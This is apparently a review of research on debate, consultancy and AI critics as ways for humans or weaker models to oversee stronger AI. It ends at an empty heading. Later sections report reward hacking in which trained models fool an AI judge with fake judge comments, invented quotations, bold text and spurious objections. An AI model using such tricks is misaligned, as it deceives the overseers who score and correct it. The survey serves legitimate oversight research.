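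Elasky and colleagues object that assigned answers also make consultancy a weak alternative to debate. A judge who trusts a consultant with a randomly assigned answer will be right 50% of the time, however much the consultant knows. In *Open consultancy*, Roger (2024) instead proposes letting the consultant choose its own answer and training it to be as convincing as possible. After training, the user accepts the answer it chooses. If the truth is easier to argue for than a falsehood, even a consultant that would otherwise mislead people should learn to choose the truth. Irving and colleagues have essentially the same hope for debate, which adds an opponent.

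Roger argues that this could work better than debate when judges are unpredictable. Suppose true arguments are slightly more convincing on average, but individual arguments vary a lot in how convincing they seem. If the average advantage is a fifth of the standard deviation for a single argument, a judge who compares one argument for each side will pick the truth only about 56% of the time. But a consultant that can't predict the variation does best by always choosing the truth. The example assumes that a rebuttal doesn't change how convincing an argument is, which Roger admits is unrealistic.

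A researcher who had assigned answers in earlier experiments replied that this was done to measure how much information each method gives the judge. If a model is already right 90% of the time, a judge can score 90% by deferring to it, which makes the methods hard to tell apart. The researcher also pointed out that debaters trained to win would choose their own answers, so debate can have the same advantage as open consultancy. The fair comparison is between two methods that both allow this choice. Roger agreed that debate used for training would have this benefit, and that assigned answers can be useful when the aim is to improve debate. He still thinks someone looking for the best way to use an untrusted expert should compare debate with the strongest alternative.

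Khan, another debate researcher, questions whether the truth has any advantage in consultancy. He says he could write one plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and a judge who saw only one might accept it. In a debate, the judge would see both and have to choose between them. If Khan is right, a consultant free to choose its answer has no reason to choose the true one. Roger accepts that debate will probably work better with very capable systems, because interactions between arguments often matter. But he thinks only experiments can show when this starts to matter and on which tasks.

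## Debate and one-sided advice with human judges

Early experiments with human judges were discouraging. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) had people who knew a long passage write convincing arguments for a right and a wrong answer to a question about it. Judges who had not read the whole passage saw both arguments and chose an answer. The arguments did not make them more accurate. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments, in case judges needed to see each side reply to the other. Judges still did about as well without any arguments as with them.

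### Debates about a hidden text

Two later experiments used longer debates and found that judges did better with debate than with consultancy. Michael and colleagues recruited mostly student debaters from New York University, who could read a science-fiction story that the judge could not. They could show the judge short quotations from it, which the software marked as genuine. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, which is no real difference.

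GPT-4 was unconvincing when it argued for wrong answers, which made consultancy look better. Judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for a wrong answer, but only 74% when it argued for a right one. Human consultants who argued for wrong answers fooled the judge 40% of the time.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported better results from AI debaters on the same kind of story. The debaters drafted 16 versions of each argument, and a model picked the one most likely to persuade. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 78% after a consultancy, compared with 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. Letting judges ask questions during a debate did not make them more accurate.

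Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the AI experts were, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made it less accurate. Persuasive debaters also had a larger advantage when they defended the right answer. So lying did seem harder than refuting a lie on these questions, as the case for debate requires.

But because the story is hidden from the judge, debate is partly a way of retrieving evidence. The judge mainly lacks facts, and each debater searches the story for passages that favour its own answer, so the judge gets evidence for both. A consultant defending a wrong answer has no reason to show the passage that would refute it. Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of the consultancies where the judge chose wrongly, the judge had failed to get key evidence from a dishonest consultant. Khan and colleagues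 found that this was the most common cause of error in their consultancies too.

The choice of evidence mattered more than the amount. In the experiment with human experts, consultants revealed an average of 5.8% of the story, while debaters revealed only 3.5%. A neutral search tool that found the best passages for each answer might therefore have helped judges as much as a debate, but neither study tested one.

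Khan and colleagues limit their conclusion to cases where debaters can show verified evidence. Without it, the debater with the wrong answer could invent a story in which that answer is right. The judges also began with no real opinion, so these experiments can't show how debate affects an answer someone already holds.

### Judges with opinions about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose a subject on which people have opinions, COVID-19. They recruited 68 Americans, half with mainstream views about it and half with sceptical ones, and asked them to judge whether specific claims were true, such as that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical masks. Each judge gave an answer, went through three rounds with two debaters or one consultant, and answered again. GPT-4o played both roles and could cite reference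 sources.

Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies. Rahman and colleagues also separated the consultants who agreed with the judge's first answer from those who disagreed, which gives a rare comparison of supportive and opposing feedback. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

| What the judge heard | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers corrupted |
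|---|---|---|
| A consultant supporting the judge's answer | 17 of 90 (19%) | 14 of 135 (10%) |
| A consultant opposing the judge's answer | 62 of 83 (75%) | 71 of 140 (51%) |
| A debate between both sides | 74 of 165 (45%) | 43 of 283 (15%) |

When a single consultant disagreed with them, judges corrected most of their wrong answers but also abandoned half of their right ones. Their overall accuracy fell from 62.8% to 58.7%, while the accuracy of judges who heard only support rose slightly, from 60.0% to 61.3%. Rahman and colleagues write that disagreement often triggered resistance, but judges changed their answer in 60% of the sessions in which the consultant disagreed with them, and they gave in too easily when the consultant was wrong.

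Judges in debates heard a supporting argument as well as an opposing one. They corrected fewer of their mistakes than judges who heard only opposition, but kept far more of their right answers. By the accuracy formula, these rates mean that an opposing argument alone helps only judges who start out right less than 60% of the time, while a debate helps those who start below about 75%. The supporting argument was therefore useful here, though it had made little difference to people solving the Paul and Linda puzzle, where opposing arguments almost never led anyone to abandon a right answer.

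The comparison is imperfect. A consultant had all three rounds to itself and answered the judge's questions, while a debater shared the judge's attention with an opponent. The 896 sessions also came from only 68 people, so the rates are less precise than the session counts suggest.

Debate improved accuracy by about seven points for both mainstream and sceptical judges. Consultancy lowered accuracy by 7.5 points among mainstream judges but raised it by five among sceptics. When a consultant argued against a judge's correct answer, mainstream judges abandoned it 61% of the time, compared with 39% for sceptics.

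This is a weaker test of firmly held false beliefs than it sounds, because the two groups started out almost equally accurate. Among judges in debates, those with mainstream views were initially right 64% of the time and sceptics 62%. Believing that masks work, for example, gives a judge no obvious advantage on a claim about which masks work best. Still, debate corrected a third of the wrong answers in which judges had been at least 70% confident.

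### When the model is usually right

Judges have little reason to defer to a consultant whose answer was assigned, but users of a real AI system may know that it is usually right. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested judges who knew this about their model. The 192 participants each got four two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. They answered alone, talked to a language model that they knew was right most of the time, and answered again. The researchers had chosen each person's questions so that the model, when asked directly, got three of the four right.

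People's accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the model alone scored 75%, so the average participant would have done better by accepting its answers.

Half the participants had first read arguments by the model for both answers. They moved less towards the model's preferred answer than the other participants did, and were more accurate when that answer was wrong. But the model was wrong on only a quarter of the questions, and overall accuracy was not significantly higher for people who read the arguments (73%) than for those who did not (69%). The people who read the arguments gave less accurate probabilities, probably because they distrusted a model that was usually right.

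The benefit on questions the model got wrong is suggestive, but it came from an exploratory analysis, and the model did not always stick to its wrong answers. In 72 conversations, someone reached the right answer although the model had got the question wrong beforehand. In 20 of these, the model had argued for the right answer. In most of the others, people caught it contradicting itself or combined its replies to different questions. A more consistent model would give people fewer chances to do this.

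In a second study, Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers web access and more time. For each of 48 questions, the freelancers saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, then spent about 20 minutes on research. Half of them also received a list of questions from GPT-4 that they could investigate to check its answer. The list did not help. Freelancers who received it scored 73%, and the others scored 74%. After the research, people were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when that answer was wrong.

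Recchia and colleagues attribute the misplaced confidence to confirmation bias (also called myside bias). That is plausible, but some of these questions may have been hard to research even with an open mind. Ten people who researched them without seeing GPT-4's answer also scored 73% on average, though individual scores varied widely. Seeing the answer therefore doesn't seem to have lowered accuracy much, if at all.

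These studies set a higher standard for debate than consultancy with assigned answers does. Recchia and colleagues knew of no public experiment with human judges in which an oversight method had beaten open consultancy by a modern frontier model.

### Ten unfamiliar technologies

Carro and colleagues ran the largest of these studies, with 507 people in five online experiments. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as exascale computing and mirror life, a hypothetical form of life built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules. Each judge first chose between a true and a false general statement about one topic, for example that people have developed supersonic aircraft or that they have not. The researchers aimed for equal numbers of judges with true and false general beliefs.

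Judges then chose between two specific statements and rated their confidence. On supersonic aircraft, for example, the true statement might be that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one that it funded exploratory research into them and gave up because they were not viable. Judges chose again after a debate or a consultancy. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated for three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn, and the same model acted as the consultant. Each person judged only one exchange, so nobody could learn from earlier ones.

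In the main debate experiment, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among 92 judges (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests). In the consultancy experiment, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among 80 judges, a change that could easily be due to chance. But consultancy raised judges' average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100.

The debate group started ten points lower than the consultancy group, which favours debate when their gains are compared. The consultancy group had 48 judges with true general beliefs and 32 with false ones, while the debate group had 47 and 45. If the debate judges had started at 51.3%, with the same correction and corruption rates, they would have gained about 12 points instead of 16.

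The main experiment's 16-point gain was also the largest. In two other experiments, people judged the same kind of debate alone before discussing it, and their accuracy rose by 11 and 4 points. Across all three, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6% among 324 judges, so about ten points is a better estimate of the gain than 16.

Carro and colleagues don't report a direct test of debate against consultancy for human judges, and their figures suggest that one would be inconclusive. After the exchange, 57.6% of judges in the main debate experiment and 48.8% in the consultancy experiment were right, a difference that chance could easily produce with such small groups (p ≈ 0.3). Comparing the changes in accuracy gives stronger evidence for debate, but including the other two debate experiments reduces that difference to about 13 points, which could also be due to chance. The experiments were separate,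 and judges earned about £17 an hour for the main debate task and £11.50 for consultancy, so effort may have differed too.

The difference in corruption rates is much clearer. It also appears in the COVID-19 study, as counts worked out from both papers show:

| Study | Format | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Consultancy | 79 of 173 (46%) | 85 of 275 (31%) |
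| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 74 of 165 (45%) | 43 of 283 (15%) |
| Carro and colleagues | Consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate, three experiments | 58 of 167 (35%) | 25 of 157 (16%) |

Debates did not correct a larger share of mistakes than consultancies in either study. They did better because fewer judges were talked out of right answers. When a judge is right and her consultant is dishonest, nobody defends her answer, whereas in a debate someone always does. This is a good reason to let judges hear both sides, but it isn't evidence that opposition makes people reason better, because consultancies corrected at least as large a share of mistakes without it.

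People with false general beliefs gained more from the main debate experiment (20% to 44%) than people with true ones (62% to 70%), but they also started with twice as many wrong answers. They corrected 13 of 36, nearly the same rate as the others, who corrected 6 of 18. A false belief about the topic did not noticeably make people harder to persuade. However, the topics were unfamiliar, so most judges probably cared little about them.

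Unlike the debates about stories, these had no hidden text or verified quotations, and the researchers told judges not to look anything up. Debate can evidently help a little even under these conditions. But the rule that each debater had to argue from its general statement may have made the false side easier to spot. The debater defending the false account of American policy had to maintain that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft, while its opponent could describe Concorde. A debater free to choose its own false statement would probably pick a less sweeping one. Even so, 42% of judges in the main experiment chose the false statement after the debate.

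### Related questions, votes and discussion

If a debate gives people a better understanding of a topic, it should also help them with related questions. In another experiment, 89 people answered a question, read a debate about one aspect of a topic, and then answered a new question about a different aspect. For instance, they might read about American policy on supersonic flight and then say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. They were right 50.6% of the time on the first question and 58.4% on the second.

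Carro and colleagues conclude that the benefit appeared to transfer, since people did about as well on the new question as judges in the main experiment did on the debated question. The evidence is weak, because the result was not significantly better than guessing and the difference between the two experiments could plausibly be anywhere from 15 points worse to 13 points better. People also answered different questions before and after the debate, and one may have been easier.

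Voting produced the highest accuracy. The researchers formed 72 groups of three from people who had separately judged the same debate. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the person's confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. Across the experiments that supplied the votes, about 59% of individual judges were right after the debate. A majority of three independent judges with that accuracy would be right about 63% of the time, so the simple vote did as well as one would expect from combining judgments.

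Judges' confidence also helped show which verdicts to trust. Among people who had judged debates, 61% were right overall, compared with 75% of those who gave a confidence of at least 85. Only 28% of judges were that confident, so a supervisor who relied on this threshold would have to settle most questions another way.

Discussion did not improve accuracy. In one experiment, 127 people judged a debate and then talked about it in small groups for three to ten minutes, with a coordinator who encouraged everyone to take part. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another experiment, 105 people each discussed the debate with two language models, one assigned to each side. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be due to chance.

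Unlike the students who won over their groups with a proof, someone who correctly decides that a real supercomputer reached a certain speed cannot prove it to the others. People who had read the same debate also had little new information to share.

### AI judges of the same debates

Carro and colleagues had language models judge the same debates. These judges already answered most questions correctly, so they had less room to improve than people did. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% (p = 0.044). Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although this could be due to chance (p = 0.068). Three other proprietary models changed by three points or less.

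The two models started with almost the same accuracy, so the difference between them came from how they revised their answers. GPT-5.2 corrected 13 of 30 wrong answers and abandoned only 2 of 168 right ones. Claude corrected 5 of 28 and abandoned 17 of 162. Claude's corruption rate of 10% was lower than that of the human judges, but it still abandoned more right answers than it corrected wrong ones, because it had started with far more right answers than wrong ones.

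The researchers created AI judges with false beliefs by telling a model in its instructions that it held a certain general belief and should answer from that perspective. When Claude was given a false belief, its accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% after a debate but rose from 11% to 21% after a consultancy.

| AI judge | Implanted belief | Format | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
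| Claude Sonnet 4 | True | Debate | 91.4% | 93.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | True | Consultancy | 92.0% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | False | Debate | 13.1% | 8.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | False | Consultancy | 11.0% | 21.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | False | Debate | 16.7% | 5.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | False | Debate | 3.5% | 20.2% |

In a debate, Claude seems to have used the argument for its implanted belief to settle on that belief. In a consultancy, it heard only one side and sometimes deferred to it, which helped when Claude's belief was false and hurt when it was true. Taken alone, the fall from 13.1% to 8.1% could be due to chance, but accuracy among the judges with false beliefs also fell after debate in all seven of the study's experiments with panels.

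It is less clear how much this reveals about stubbornness. The model judges had instructions to rely only on the implanted belief and the arguments, and to set aside their general knowledge. They could revise the belief if the debate gave them strong enough reasons, but a model that kept it may just have been playing its assigned role. People with false beliefs had no such instructions, and debate made them more accurate. Gemini 2.5 Pro also improved a good deal under the same instructions as Claude, so the outcome depends on the model.

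Rahman and colleagues had more success with AI judges that imitated people. They gave GPT-4o the backgrounds and COVID-19 beliefs of their human judges. When the debaters also had these details, GPT-4o answered correctly after 78.5% of debates, compared with 70.1% for the human judges. Carro and colleagues suggest that the two studies may differ in how strongly the implanted beliefs overrode the models' existing knowledge.

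Three small open models did badly as judges, partly because the order of the arguments swayed them. Without an implanted belief, Llama 3.1 8B was right in 83% of debates when the argument for the true statement came first and in 42% when it came second. For Gemma 3 4B, the figures were 68% and 27%. Judges like these would reward debaters for speaking first as well as for being right.

### Conformity in panels of AI judges

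Each panel had three or seven AI judges, some implanted with true beliefs and others with false ones. One side always had a majority of one. The judges gave their verdicts on a debate separately, then discussed it over three rounds.

In panels of three copies of Claude, judges tended to adopt the majority's view, whether or not it was right. A judge in the minority after the debate changed its answer during the discussion 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to agree, the figures were 54% and 5%. When it didn't have to agree, the discussion made judges with false beliefs more accurate and those with true beliefs less accurate, so average accuracy stayed at about 50%.

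Requiring agreement lowered the share of panels with the right answer from 49% to 44%. However, the researchers counted panels that reached no agreement as wrong, and these made up about 4% of the total. Most of the drop could therefore be due to deadlock rather than agreement on a wrong answer.

Judges in the minority also gave up right answers more often than wrong ones (26% versus 18% in panels of three). Carro and colleagues suggest that false positions may be more persuasive when the judges are copies of the same model. But the difference could be due to chance, or the judges may have held false beliefs more firmly than true ones.

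Panels that mixed different models and gave each judge a different demographic background did better. In mixed panels of seven, discussion raised average accuracy from 58% to 64%, and judges in the minority were more likely to give up a wrong answer (28%) than a right one (11%). The researchers made both changes at once, so they can't tell which helped. Some of the added models had also corrected false beliefs better than Claude when judging alone, so their presence may have mattered more than diversity.

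## Critics, weaker AI judges and training by debate

In several experiments, people judged more accurately after a debate than after hearing a single adviser. However, the experiments did not separate the effect of hearing an objection from the effect of the debaters competing. If most of the benefit comes from one good objection, a supervisor could ask a critic to look for faults instead of running a debate.

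### Help with finding flaws

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models at OpenAI to criticise short summaries of stories and articles. People who were given eight critiques from the best model found about 50% more flaws in summaries than people working unaided. For some of the summaries, the researchers had asked the writers to include a flaw that was hard to spot. Readers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with the model's help and 27% without it.

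The writers of these misleading summaries also checked whether each criticism was valid. They accepted similar shares of the criticisms from assisted readers (71%) and unaided readers (73%). But assisted readers made more criticisms, both valid and invalid. Going by the reported averages, valid criticisms rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary with assistance, and invalid ones from about 0.23 to 0.39.

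McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, tried the same idea on computer code. They paid programmers to hide subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written, and trained a version of GPT-4 to find them. This critic caught substantially more of the bugs than paid reviewers did, even though reviewers typically spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. It also reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems much more often than people did. These results are linked, because a longer list of reported problems is more likely to include any particular bug. Reviewers who edited the model's critiques caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

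The critic also checked answers in ChatGPT's training data that a first reviewer had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, a second reviewer read the critique and reassessed the answer. In 24% of these cases, the second reviewer agreed there was a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly poor ratings to 6% of answers first rated flawless. The comparison probably overstates how much critiques help reviewers, since the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged. Some reviewers may also have accepted false objections.

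In both studies, people saw criticism of an answer, but nobody defended the answer. The studies show that critics help people find flaws, but not whether people then make better decisions about whole answers. A reviewer given a long list of real and imaginary faults might reject too many good answers.

### A weaker model as the judge

Human review is slow and expensive, so developers often use AI judges. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate with judges weaker than the debaters. Debate beat consultancy, but it beat asking the judge to answer the question directly only on some tasks. The researchers acknowledged that consultancy with assigned answers was probably an easy baseline. Debate's gains over consultancy were smaller in mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge could see everything the debaters saw, than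 in earlier experiments that hid a text from the judge. Later results with AI judges are also mixed. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate made GPT-5.2 more accurate but not Claude Sonnet 4.

Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps such judges. They used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which require working out a rule from example grids and applying it to a new one. A strong model, the proposer, wrote a solution, and a copy of that model, the critic, said whether it agreed. After two rounds of speeches, a weaker model judged the solution. They compared this with open consultancy, which had the same proposer but no critic. The judge could see everything the debaters saw.

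Elasky and colleagues scored judges by macro-F1 instead of accuracy, because most solutions to the programming problems were correct and a judge could get high accuracy by accepting everything. The F1 score for correct solutions is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is the share of accepted solutions that are correct and *R* is the share of correct solutions that the judge accepts. Macro-F1 averages this score with the equivalent score for incorrect solutions. If 74% of solutions are correct, a judge that accepts them all is 74% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 43%, because its F1 score for incorrect solutions is zero.

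| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 from debate over consultancy, in points (95% interval) | Judge checked the solution: consultancy | Judge checked the solution: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) | 100% | 100% |
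| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) | 67% | 53% |

Debate clearly helped in three pairings and had no detectable effect in the other two. The gain in the first pairing depends on how the judge is instructed. The original instructions told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and verify the solution independently. When Elasky and colleagues removed those two instructions, the judge did much better in consultancies but only slightly better in debates, so the gain from debate shrank from 14.0 points to 7.3. They consider the smaller figure more reliable.

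The judges improved mainly by rejecting more wrong solutions. In the three successful pairings, their acceptance rate for wrong solutions was 7 to 10 percentage points lower in debates than in consultancies, and they rejected about as many correct solutions in both. A proposer that defends its own solution makes a judge more willing to accept it, whether or not it is correct. A critic can give the judge a specific reason to reject it, such as an input on which the program fails.

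However, some of the benefit came from the critic agreeing with solutions. When Claude Opus 4.5 judged the solutions without any speeches, it rejected too many correct ones. Adding the critic's opening statement raised its acceptance rate by 33 percentage points for correct solutions and 8.5 points for wrong ones. The critic apparently helped mostly by supporting good solutions that the judge could not work out for itself, which an opponent required to disagree every time could not have done.

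### What the critic and the judge have to do

Elasky and colleagues think debate helps only when two conditions hold. First, the critic must be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. In both pairings where debate failed, the critic was about as good at this as a judge that saw only the solution, so the judge had nothing to gain from the critiques. In all five pairings, the stronger model was better at checking solutions than at producing them, but this was not enough to make debate useful.

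Second, the judge must treat an objection as a claim to check. If the critic says that a program crashes on an empty list, the judge can trace what the program does with that input. Or it can treat the objection as testimony and decide whether the critic or the proposer sounds more reliable. The researchers read samples of the judges' correct verdicts to see how often the judges had worked through the solution themselves. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the judges did this much less often when a critic was present. When gpt-oss-20B saw only the critic's opening statement, its rate fell to 16%.

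The evidence for the first condition is stronger. When the researchers replaced the judge in the first pairing with a model as strong as the critic, the gain from debate fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. The judge's score in debates hardly changed, but it needed less help to judge the proposer's solutions. (Letting weak judges confer may not be a substitute for a stronger judge. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJury*, found that discussion made small models less accurate at marking solutions, even with the reference answer in front of them.)

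It is harder to tell whether the second condition matters, because both conditions failed in the same two pairings. In the three successful pairings, the judge's score after hearing the critic was within three points of the critic's score. A judge that copied the critic without checking would have done about as well, so the first condition alone could explain all five results. Checking should matter more when the critic has a reason to mislead the judge. These critics had little reason to, since they were free to agree and had not been trained to win.

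Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. All three successes involved the more capable models, so something else about those models might explain the pattern. Programming problems are also much easier to check than most of the questions for which people want scalable oversight. A judge can work through a counterexample to a program, but there may be no similar test of an objection to a research plan.

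### How much the contest adds

Elasky and colleagues also tested a version in which the judge saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement. In the successful pairings, the rebuttals made almost no difference. The judge did about as well without them as it did after a full debate, and it reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time.

The benefit of having a second model examine the first solution wasn't simply due to the extra computation. On the programming problems, Elasky and colleagues tried two consultants, each defending its own solution. Compared with a single consultant, this made no clear difference to the larger judge and made the smaller one worse.

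An earlier experiment with a hidden text also found little benefit from rebuttals. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, had language models argue about short stories that the judge could not read. They compared debate with three forms of consultancy:

| What the judge saw | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant, arguing for an assigned answer | 68% |
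| A consultant for each answer, judged separately, with the two results averaged | 72% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged together | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

The consultants never saw each other's arguments, so seven of the nine points between a single consultant and a debate came from hearing both sides without any rebuttal. The other two points may not have come from rebuttals either, because the researchers trained the debaters and the consultants differently. One-turn debates, in which neither side could reply, helped the judge as much as two-turn debates.

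Both experiments suggest that the judge needs an objection to an answer but gains little from the back-and-forth that follows. This conclusion applies to fixed models, with no further training. If nobody can reply to a critic, it has more freedom to mislead the judge, and training could teach it to do so.

### Reward hacking

So far the answers were fixed, and only the judge's verdicts could improve. When the verdicts serve as training rewards, better verdicts don't guarantee a better model, because the model may learn to exploit the judge's remaining mistakes.

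Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) observed this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a language model to solve mathematics problems, with rewards based on the verdicts of another model, the judge. The solver learned to add comments to its solutions that looked as though the judge or a critic had written them. It also adopted an authoritative tone, skipped steps and declared some problems flawed. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained the fake comments. The judge wrote shorter assessments, down from about 3,000 words to 500, and accepted more and more wrong answers. The solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

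This is reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting errors in the scoring instead of doing the task better. The "RLAIF" in the paper's title stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge replaces human raters. The method is most useful for tasks that no program can mark, but on those tasks developers cannot easily tell when a rising reward no longer reflects better work.

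Kenton and colleagues chose mathematics so that they could compare the judge's verdicts with the true answers. The model being trained, called the policy, was a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training and could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. The policy started slightly below that level but soon passed it.

In the baseline, the judge read each solution and voted on it eight times, and the policy's reward was the share of votes in its favour. In the debate version, the policy also played the critic, writing a short critique of the solution that the judge read before voting. If six of the eight votes favoured the solution, the proposer's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. Kenton and colleagues also trained the policy using an answer key to reward only right answers, which gave a rough upper limit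 on what the other methods could achieve.

On problems that the policy had not trained on, accuracy peaked at 72.6% in the baseline, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with the answer key. Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between the baseline and the answer key ((74.7 − 72.6)/(77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45). The gap is only 4.7 percentage points, so this amounts to about two more correct answers per hundred problems.

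The larger difference came later in training, when accuracy in the baseline fell from its peak but accuracy with debate stayed close to its peak for much longer. The judge also remained good at telling right answers from wrong ones. Without an answer key, developers cannot see when accuracy has peaked, so a method that doesn't require them to stop at the right moment has a practical advantage.

Slower learning may explain some of this stability. To keep training stable, Kenton and colleagues made the policy learn in steps a quarter as large in the debate version as in the baseline, and only half of each batch trained it to solve problems. The three baseline runs differed only in their random starting conditions, so they don't show whether a baseline that learned more slowly would also have been stable. However, late in training the debate proposer did not show the kinds of hacking seen in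 the baseline, although it still skipped steps and occasionally called a problem flawed. The size of the difference in peak accuracy is also uncertain. It comes from four debate runs, three baseline runs and a single run with the answer key, and the researchers say their statistics overstate confidence because they treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

### When the critic exploits the judge

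The critic gets its reward from the same judge, so it can hack the judge too. In early experiments with no limit on length, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favour long arguments. Kenton and colleagues prevented this by penalising critiques of more than 50, 100 or 150 words. They think hacking the judge is probably the default result of training by debate unless developers restrict the players. The drawback of word limits is that some errors take more than 150 words to explain.

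Telling the critic to be honest did not help. Its usual instructions described it as an "Honest Broker" that should confirm correct solutions and report only errors that mattered. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did. It pointed out steps that the proposer had skipped, but it also quibbled over the wording of problems. A critic told to make the strongest case against every solution ended up behaving the same way. The critic earned a reward only when the judge voted against the solution, and this affected its behavior more than the instructions did.

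The same thing happened in the other direction when Kenton and colleagues told the proposer to give wrong answers. At first it sometimes revealed the instruction, with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Later it ignored the instruction and solved the problems, and its accuracy peaked at about the usual level, with or without a critic. The result is encouraging, but the test was mild, as the researchers say. A bad instruction in a prompt is probably easier to train away than a habit the model learned earlier.

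The critic behaved worst with a weaker judge. Kenton and colleagues stopped the judge from reasoning privately and limited its assessments to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. The critic began to invent quotations from the solution, claim falsely that the proposer had misread the question, and write in bold and capital letters. The judge was easily swayed. Even so, debate worked better than the baseline, and better still when the proposer could reply to the critique, although a reply had made no difference with the stronger judge.

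This suggests that a debate might be more useful than a single objection when the critic has learned to bluff a weak judge, because the proposer then has something to expose. But the proposer did not always argue well, since it also learned to use capital letters and make accusations against the critic. In the study by Elasky and colleagues, rebuttals added nothing to the opening statements, but the critics were untrained and free to agree.

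Kenton and colleagues also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), who used easier mathematics problems, most of which their policy could already solve. To leave room for improvement, they limited how long the policy could reason. The proposer became more accurate during training, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

Answers can improve in training even while a critic misleads the judge, because training depends on whether better answers are rewarded more than worse ones, not on how many verdicts are correct. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of solutions are right and that the critic's complaints lead the judge to reject 80% of the right solutions and 95% of the wrong ones. Only 42.5% of the verdicts are correct, which is worse than tossing a coin. But the judge accepts 20% of the right solutions and only 5% of the wrong ones, so a right solution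 is still four times as likely to be rewarded.

A judge that is right 95% of the time before training can become useless if the policy learns one trick that always works on it. A judge's accuracy on untrained models is therefore a poor guide to how well a method will work in training.

### Debaters that learn to quote

Arnesen and colleagues had previously trained a small Llama 3 model to win debates by persuading a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo, which could not read the stories being debated. They measured a different result, the judge's accuracy, which was four percentage points higher with the fully trained debaters than with the same debaters before this training. Training consultants to be more persuasive produced no such improvement.

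The debaters also learned better habits than the consultants. By the end of training, their speeches contained almost twice as many words quoted from the story as before. The consultants seemed to quote less, though the drop was barely significant, and 98% of the quotations in their second speeches repeated ones from their first. The versions of the debater that did best with the original judge also did best when GPT-4o was the judge (a correlation of 0.98), whereas the correlation for consultants was 0.51. This may be because the consultants learned the quirks of one judge, while the debaters learned something more generally persuasive.

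This shows that training by debate can produce more useful arguments, but not that it makes a model more truthful. The researchers told each debater which answer to defend, so the models could get better at defending both right and wrong answers but had no chance to learn to choose the right one. Kenton and colleagues let the proposer choose its own answer, so their experiment is a more direct test of what Irving and colleagues had in mind.

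### Whether the critic has to learn

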